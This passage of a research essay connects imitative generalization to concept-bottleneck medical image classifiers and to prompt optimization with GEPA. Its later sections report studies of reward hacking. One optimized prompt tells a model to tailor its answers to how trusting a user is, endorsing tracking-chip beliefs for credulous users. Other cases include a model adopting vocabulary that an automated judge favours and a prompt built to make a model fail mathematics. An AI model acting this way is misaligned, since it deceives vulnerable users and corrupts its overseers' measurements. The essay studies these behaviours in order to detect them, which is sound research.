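| HypoRefine | 4.21 | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| NotebookLM | 3.65 | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| HyperWrite | 3.32 | 61.6% | 58.6% |

The most plausible set of hypotheses was also the most accurate, but of the other two, the more plausible set was less accurate. Three sets are too few to establish a relationship, and only HypoRefine had used labelled reviews. Comparing each hypothesis's plausibility rating with its accuracy would be more informative, particularly among hypotheses that fitted the original reviews equally well.

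The same paper has rare evidence on how well people can use machine-written hypotheses. The researchers randomly divided 60 participants into two groups and gave one group three hypotheses. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on fake reviews and from 59% to 73% on AI-written stories. People can therefore use such hypotheses to answer new questions, as the last step of imitative generalization requires. The researchers chose the hypotheses by how much they helped a model, and did not test whether more plausible ones would have helped people more.

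### A classifier limited to medical concepts

Medical images provide a harder test, because shortcuts are common and the correct features are often known. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a typical shortcut, in which classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can learn to detect the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. The paper also cites a comparison across four collections of chest X-rays in which no network architecture was consistently robust to a change of data.

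Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, trace the problem partly to the prior built into the networks. They trained a simple classifier on the outputs of untrained vision networks. On everyday photographs, the classifier was 30.7% accurate with the best network's outputs and 16.0% accurate with raw pixels, so that network's architecture alone favoured useful features. On X-rays, raw pixels did better, by 53.2% to 50.6%.

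Their remedy, KnoBo, is a concept bottleneck model. It first scores an image on a list of readable concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone.

1. GPT-4 reads passages from medical documents and writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The questions must be answerable from the image and may not name the disease. Each new question becomes a search query for more passages, and the final list has 150 questions.
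2. For each question, a language model reads 2,000 written reports on other images and marks whether each report implies a "yes". A small classifier then learns to answer the question from the image.
3. A linear layer gives every question a weight for each diagnosis. A language model states in advance whether the weight should be positive or negative, and training penalises departures from that sign.

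The penalty is the average of |tanh(w) − s| over all the weights, where w is a weight and s is its expected sign, +1 or −1. The function tanh maps w to a value between −1 and 1. If the expected sign is positive, this term is 0.04 for a weight of 2 and 1.96 for a weight of −2.

Yang and colleagues write their objective as

log P(C) + log P(θ) + log P(y | I, C, θ),

where C is the list of concepts, θ is the set of weights, I is the image and y is the label. This has the same form as the objective of imitative generalization, with the prior split between the concepts and their weights. In practice, the researchers fix the concepts first and then train the weights.

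For the main test, they made ten datasets in which each of two diagnoses came from a different group of patients. For example, the training X-rays for one diagnosis might all come from men and those for the other from women, with the pairing reversed in the test set. Other datasets used age, race, skin colour, the patient's position or the hospital. A classifier that had learned to recognise the group would be right in training and wrong on the test, like one that identified huskies by the snow around them.

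The table gives average accuracy on these reversed test sets and on ten ordinary datasets, which the researchers had split at random.

| Classifier | X-rays, reversed | Skin, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network, fully trained | 17.0 | 47.6 | 70.2 | 84.3 |
| Linear layer on the network's fixed features | 30.7 | 52.1 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| The same, after training the features on KnoBo's concept labels | 55.1 | 59.1 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
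| LaBo: concepts chosen using the shortcut-ridden training data | 34.8 | 51.4 | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| PCBM-h: KnoBo's concepts plus an unrestricted predictor | 30.6 | 52.0 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 58.8 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 78.1 |

On the reversed sets, KnoBo beat the fully trained network by 41.8 points for X-rays and 22.9 for skin images. On ordinary data, it scored 1.6 points below the best method for X-rays and 6.2 below for skin images. The larger gap for skin images may be due to weaker concept training, because the researchers had no doctors' reports for those images and used captions written by GPT-4V instead.

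An accuracy of 58.8% is still poor for a choice between two diagnoses. KnoBo scored 38.8% when the shortcut was the patient's age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position, so it was still partly following the shortcut. Some genuine medical findings may be more common in older patients, or in those too ill to stand, in which case concepts based on those findings would still be linked to age or position.

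### Why the medical test comes close

In KnoBo's training data, the disease and the patient group both predict the label, but in the test data they predict opposite labels. Medical knowledge gives a reason to rely on the disease. Few other experiments test a human view of what should matter against a shortcut that works on the training data.

The shortcut even fits the training data better than a medical rule does. In the dataset that paired diagnoses with two X-ray collections, the fully trained network was 99.9% accurate on familiar cases and 0.1% accurate on cases where that pairing was reversed. Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 on each of the 5,000 training images, and a medical rule gives it 0.9. The shortcut's log-likelihood is then more than 500 natural-log units higher, which is far more than a human prior could outweigh.

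KnoBo counters this lead mainly by excluding rules about where an X-ray came from. Its questions cover medical findings, so the final layer cannot directly represent such rules, which amounts to giving them a prior of zero. For the same reason, KnoBo cannot learn a real sign of disease that its list of questions omits. The penalty on the weights is also stronger than an ordinary prior. Training normally averages the prediction loss over cases, so the penalty keeps its relative strength as the dataset grows, whereas a Bayesian prior has less influence.

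PCBM-h uses KnoBo's concepts but adds a predictor that can use any feature of the image, and it did no better on the reversed sets than a linear layer with no concepts. A sensible text therefore gives little protection if the system can also use features the text doesn't describe. Barnes has a similar worry about a hypothesis that tells people to copy a neural network.

### Separating plausibility from other explanations

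LaBo's result suggests that short, readable text isn't enough. Like KnoBo, LaBo predicts from a list of concepts, but it selects them for each dataset using the training images. It did little better than the linear layer on reversed X-rays and slightly worse on skin images. LaBo also matches concepts to images with a general model, whereas KnoBo trains a classifier for each concept. When Yang and colleagues removed those classifiers from KnoBo, its overall score fell from 73.7 to 69.9 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 on skin images.

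A small number of parameters doesn't explain KnoBo's results either. A linear classifier given as many ordinary image features as KnoBo had concepts still did worse. A related danger is that a long enough list of concepts restricts nothing. A theorem in *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows that a linear classifier using random, meaningless concepts can reproduce one that uses all the original features once there are as many concepts as features. Until then, the expected error falls linearly with the number of concepts, so 150 random concepts drawn from 768 features, a typical number for such a network, would still leave about 80% of the error.

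Concept names can also have little to do with how a model classifies images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concept names in the VLG-CBM model with meaningless text, and the model still classified some images correctly using one or two of them. VLG-CBM had labelled the images in each class using only that class's concepts, so the labels revealed the class. KnoBo is less prone to this problem because it learns its concepts from separate reports, but replacing its concept names with meaningless text would show how much their wording matters.

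The language model's own pretraining is much harder to rule out. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts without any documents, average accuracy over familiar and reversed cases was 72.9% on X-rays and 78.4% on skin. With PubMed, a database of medical research, the figures were 74.3% and 78.3%, and with textbooks they were 72.0% and 77.5%. So most of the useful knowledge was already in GPT-4, and the "textbook" prior came largely from the model. That knowledge originally came from human writers, but no person chose or approved the version that KnoBo used.

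Training on the concept labels without any readable list also produced much of the gain. It raised accuracy on reversed X-rays from 30.7% to 55.1%, compared with 58.8% for KnoBo. On skin images, the list itself contributed more.

Two medical students rated samples of the concepts for relevance, but only to check the finished lists. The average rating for each source fell between 3.67 and 3.93 out of 4, too narrow a range to show whether relevance predicts accuracy. The X-ray concepts from PubMed tied for the lowest relevance score and gave the best results.

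Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, put human preferences into training more directly. Training with labels that indicate which concepts clinical knowledge favours improved accuracy on two sets of medical images, especially on data from a new source. Experts can also intervene later by correcting a model's concept scores by hand, but *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that this does not consistently help on new kinds of medical image.

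None of these studies isolates the effect of human plausibility, because none compares hypotheses that fit D equally well and differ only in how plausible people find them. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses part of this design, with language models in place of people. Models assigned prior probabilities to hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201, a collection of measured results for neural network designs, and the researchers checked the hypotheses against those measurements. The prior probabilities predicted which hypotheses were true with an AUROC of 0.67 for the weakest model and 0.92 for the best panel of models.

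The decisive test with people would also require a D′ on which the competing hypotheses disagree. *Searching for What Matters* uses a generator that plants known causal mechanisms in its datasets. With a similar generator, researchers could keep the real mechanism, reverse a shortcut in D′, and check whether the hypothesis people had preferred still held.

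## Learning instructions in place of weights

Prompt optimization also searches for a text that works well on labelled examples, but the text consists of instructions that steer a model's behaviour. These instructions play the role of z. They can be a page or longer, which makes them closer to the long hypotheses Barnes had in mind than the single sentences in most other experiments. A model, rather than a person, still reads the instructions, and the usual score doesn't account for what people find plausible.

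### From guessing instructions to evolving them

In instruction induction, introduced in 2022, a language model reads a few solved examples of a task and writes an instruction that would explain them. Automatic Prompt Engineer, from the same year, has a model write many such instructions, tests each on cases with known answers and keeps the one that scores best. Later methods build on these two by repeating the cycle. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper about a coding assistant, describes these later methods as proposing prompts, scoring each on a small labelled batch and carrying the best into the next round.

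A score alone gives the proposer little idea of what went wrong. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) let it read a full record of each attempt along with the score.

1. The developers divide the labelled examples into a learning set and a selection set. The pool of candidates starts with one short prompt.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs the model with it on a few learning examples. It records the model's reasoning, tool calls, output and score, along with any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
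3. A second model reads the prompt and these records, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same few examples. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. If not, GEPA discards it.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

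A search that always revised the current best prompt would tend to get stuck. In the second step, GEPA therefore looks for prompts that have the top score on at least one selection example, and drops any that another prompt beats overall. It picks among the rest at random, favouring those with the top score on more examples. GEPA can therefore keep a prompt with a mediocre average if it solves a kind of case that the others fail. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule improved on the starting prompt by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

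The resulting prompts are mostly readable advice. In one task, a model had to search twice before answering a question. GEPA started from a one-line prompt and ended with a page on how to write the second search query. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person could also follow that advice, although the experiment tested it only on models.

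The average score replaces the log likelihood used in imitative generalization. The only substitute for the prior is the second model's tendency to write sensible English.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to make its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, or scored attempts, on each task.

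| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
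| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with far fewer rollouts. But GRPO gained less than four points on four of the tasks, and on IFBench it scored below the starting prompt. The table is good evidence that a model can learn quickly through text, but weaker evidence that text can hold as much as weights can, because a longer or better-tuned GRPO run might have gained more.

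The two methods also received different information. GEPA's second model could read error messages and comments, while GRPO received only a number. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats richer feedback, more efficient search and the range of behaviour a method can produce as separate explanations for results like these. Wahi reports that Chang and Chen (2026) got competitive results from a simpler prompt search and found that GRPO did better on some tasks.

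GEPA's results also depend on its starting prompt. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that when GEPA was given a defective prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. VISTA, the method the paper introduces, reached 87.6% from the same prompt. GEPA tests each rewritten prompt but not the diagnosis behind it. VISTA writes explicit hypotheses about what is wrong with a prompt, tests them in parallel and sometimes restarts from scratch.

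Learned instructions can also be long and repetitive. *PrefPO*, which introduces a competing optimizer, reports that existing methods produced prompts that were 14.7 times as long as the originals or had 34% repetitive content. Its method reduced these problems by a factor of three to five, while matching or beating the leading optimizers, including GEPA, on six of nine tasks. Repetition and padding matter for imitative generalization because people have to judge the whole text.

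There is some evidence that GEPA's prompts contain more than tricks that work on only one model. Prompts it optimized for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimized directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. But garbled prompts can also transfer between models, so this result is only weak evidence that the prompts would help people.

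### Prompts that state the exploit

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the developers wanted. The strategy is then stored in the weights, where it is hard to read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested whether GEPA would put such strategies into plain English. GEPA changes only the prompt, so any newly learned exploit has to come from the prompt.

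They built three settings with deliberate flaws in the reward.

| Setting | Task | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replying to simulated users with false or speculative beliefs, given notes on how each user has treated AI advice | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical users |
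| Word Chain | Linking words through common phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", then criticising the result | Insisting that the links are sound, because a model grader reads the criticism and may reject links it finds fault with |

Biddulph and Carroll compared the two kinds of training at similar rates of hacking. For GEPA, they checked whether the prompt described the exploit. For reinforcement learning, they checked whether the model mentioned the exploit in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. In all three settings, the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, these models very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on how trusting the users were.

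The choice of settings favoured the prompts. The researchers picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning first, so the models had little need to write about them. Hacking a coding task usually takes planning, which tends to show up in the reasoning, so the difference could be smaller on coding tasks.

One optimized prompt for Targeted Sycophancy shows how plain the description can be. It has the model check its notes on the user, then attribute the user's suspicion to delusion or stress if the user consults professionals or checks facts. If the user follows advice without question, the model should treat the suspicion as true and cite secret technology. The prompt includes sample replies about tiles that track people. In these, the model tells a sceptical user that there is no scientific evidence for this, but tells a trusting one that industrial surveillance is real and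 that tracking chips can be embedded in materials.

Anyone who read this prompt would know what the reward had taught the model and could fix the reward. However, the prompt from a single run might describe a strategy that the search found by chance. One reader of the paper suggested repeating the optimization from different random seeds to see whether the prompts converged on the same strategy.

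### Deletion as a stand-in for a prior

A readable exploit is also easy to remove. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that described reward hacking and keep the rest, which they call sanitizing the prompt. In general, the model then hacked less often, scoring lower on the proxy reward that GEPA had optimized and higher on the intended reward, which measured what the researchers wanted. The remaining instructions included legitimate lessons, such as how to find the best answer or structure a reply.

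To illustrate the effect, they shortened the Targeted Sycophancy prompt and then sanitized it. The remaining instructions were to say that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology, stress and fatigue, and to recommend something sensible such as therapy. Every user would then get the kind of reply that the original prompt prescribed only for sceptics.

Deletion partly substitutes for a human prior, because it removes text that fits the data but that people would reject. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a procedure that would count plausibility during the search instead, which can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search has found two prompts. The first combines an exploit with one useful lesson and has a proxy reward of 0.90. The second has four useful lessons and no exploit, and its proxy and intended rewards are both 0.75.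 The search returns the first prompt, whose intended reward is only 0.60 after someone deletes the exploit. A search that penalised the exploit by more than 0.15 would have returned the second prompt, with its intended reward of 0.75.

Deletion has an advantage over a prior when the data strongly supports the exploit. On half the questions in Hinted MMLU, following the hint earns the reward and a truthful answer does not, so with enough questions the data would outweigh any reasonable prior against the exploit. A person can still delete the instruction "follow the hint", however much the data favors it. KnoBo, the medical image classifier, benefited similarly from leaving out every concept that described where an X-ray came from.

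Barnes's scheme might avoid the problem if z described both the subject and the labelling. A hypothesis could state that the recorded answers follow the hints and are wrong whenever a hint appears. It would fit the data well, and people who believed it would still ignore hints when asked for the truth. GEPA's selection process does not favour such a text, because it selects prompts that increase the reward, and an accurate warning about the reward does not increase it.

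With an absolute veto, though, someone may delete a surprising instruction that is correct, and no amount of data can then restore it. A prior would let enough data overcome people's doubts about the instruction.

People also delete an instruction for different reasons than they find a hypothesis implausible. They can judge how likely it is that "the user's suspicion is objectively true", because that is a claim about the world. An instruction such as "Agree with trusting users" is neither true nor false, and people would delete it because they don't want a model to behave that way. Sanitizing a prompt mixes the two judgments. This may be useful for controlling a model, but it provides little information about people's prior over claims.

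A model made the judgments in these experiments. People could probably make them instead, because each run produces only one prompt, which takes minutes to read. Reading the reasoning behind every answer would take far longer, and readers would still miss strategies that appear only on rare inputs.

Their method for shortening prompts removes parts that do not contribute to reward. This works as a second crude prior, similar to a preference for short hypotheses. However, it would not remove an exploit, because exploits increase reward.

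### What a reader of the prompt can miss

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, but part of the gap arose because GEPA's search missed better prompts on its own. The prompts improved when GEPA was given answers from a teacher, a model already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning, even without the teacher's reasoning. This is a small example of Barnes's hope of extracting some of what a network has learned and showing it to people.

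If a trained network earns more reward than an optimized prompt, the network may have learned exploits that the prompt omits. Wahi cites a 2026 study by Liu, Mou and others, *Large language models hack rewards, and society*, in which reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods that didn't change the weights. A developer who finds no exploit in an optimized prompt therefore can't conclude that reinforcement learning would find none.

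A prompt also describes only what the optimizer had to change. An early version of Word Chain told the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism at all, even before any optimization. Because the model already did what the flawed reward favoured, GEPA didn't need to add an instruction for it. The researchers had to strengthen the request, asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, before the experiment could show what GEPA would learn from the reward. In imitative generalization, z likewise leaves out whatever its readers already know or do. This is acceptable when the readers are people whose judgment the scheme is meant to extend, but a model may have habits that nobody has endorsed.

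Deletion sometimes left phrases that still caused hacking. In Hinted MMLU, some hints took the form of a fake grading script. A prompt that called the model a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often, though it never told the model to. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers could have the same effect as an instruction. Hacking was still less common than with the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot such oddities, and they never saw GEPA write a completely unreadable prompt, as searches that choose individual tokens can.

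Some prompts have effects that would surprise even a careful person. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and the sleep of dolphins to an ordinary request for an answer in a fixed format. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the format's placeholder instead of its answer. People would find every statement in that prompt plausible and would predict almost no effect, so removing implausible text would not have prevented the drop.

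### Harmless wording and missing rules

The September 2026 paper by Wahi compares three ways of optimizing against an imperfect score: changing weights, selecting among a model's outputs, and rewriting persistent prompts. It reports no new experiments on language models but draws on Wahi's earlier account of prompt optimization in a production system. One prompt change there raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted vocabulary the judge tended to accept, but its precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

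This exploit is harder to delete than the one in Targeted Sycophancy because an instruction to use certain terms looks like an ordinary style guide and might be good advice. To recognize the exploit, a reader would have to know that the judge rewarded those terms for their own sake. Wahi separates reviewing a change to the prompt from evaluating the outputs it produces, because a sensible-looking change can still make the system worse. In the same production system, mechanical checks could reject changes that a model reviewer had approved.

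In another incident, corrupted labels led the optimizer to remove correct compliance rules. Deleting text from the prompt can't fix this, because the problem is that rules are missing. To find the missing rules, someone would have to compare the new prompt with the old one or know which rules it should include. A prior over whole texts could in principle assign such a prompt a lower probability, if the people judging it noticed the omission.

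Prompts can change a model less than training can. Wahi argues that whether this makes them safer depends on where the score is wrong, and illustrates the point with a calculation over five possible outputs. The original system has an intended reward of 0.31. The calculation represents prompting with a formula that can shift the probabilities only in a limited way.

When the score overrates rare, poor outputs, choosing the best-scoring of many samples eventually lowers the intended reward to about 0.10, while limited prompting ends at 0.60. When the score overrates a bad output that is already common, limited prompting lowers the intended reward to 0.04 as the proxy reward rises to 0.87. The formula is not a model of real prompts, but it shows why a small change is enough to exploit the score when the overrated output is already common. Capping the number of edits does not reliably prevent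 this either, because one short instruction can change behaviour a lot.

### The resemblance to imitative generalization

In June 2026, a forum commenter compared Biddulph and Carroll's method to imitative generalization, an older idea that the commenter called promising in theory but underspecified.

Both methods search for a readable text that accounts for the data, and both let people reject a strategy before a system uses it on new cases. Both also score the text only by what a reader does with it. But in these experiments the reader is a model with its own tendencies, and people judge the text after the search. The sanitized prompts were also tested on the same kinds of task as before, so the results do not show how well the remaining instructions generalize to a different D′.

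Experiments on parts of imitative generalization exist, including those by Zhong and colleagues, by Ellis, and by Liu, Zhou and colleagues. The commenter knew of no empirical work on imitative generalization, which is fair for the scheme as a whole. Researchers built these parts for other purposes, which helps explain why a search for tests of imitative generalization by name would find so little.

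GEPA could include one of the missing parts without much change. It can already use written explanations from human graders when it revises a prompt. Developers could also have people rate each candidate prompt as it enters the pool, and lower its score if the raters find its instructions implausible or unacceptable. The ratings would influence which prompts GEPA revised next, while it could still find a good prompt without the exploit. In one run on the privacy task, the best prompt was the twelfth in the pool, counting the starting prompt, so people could have read them all.
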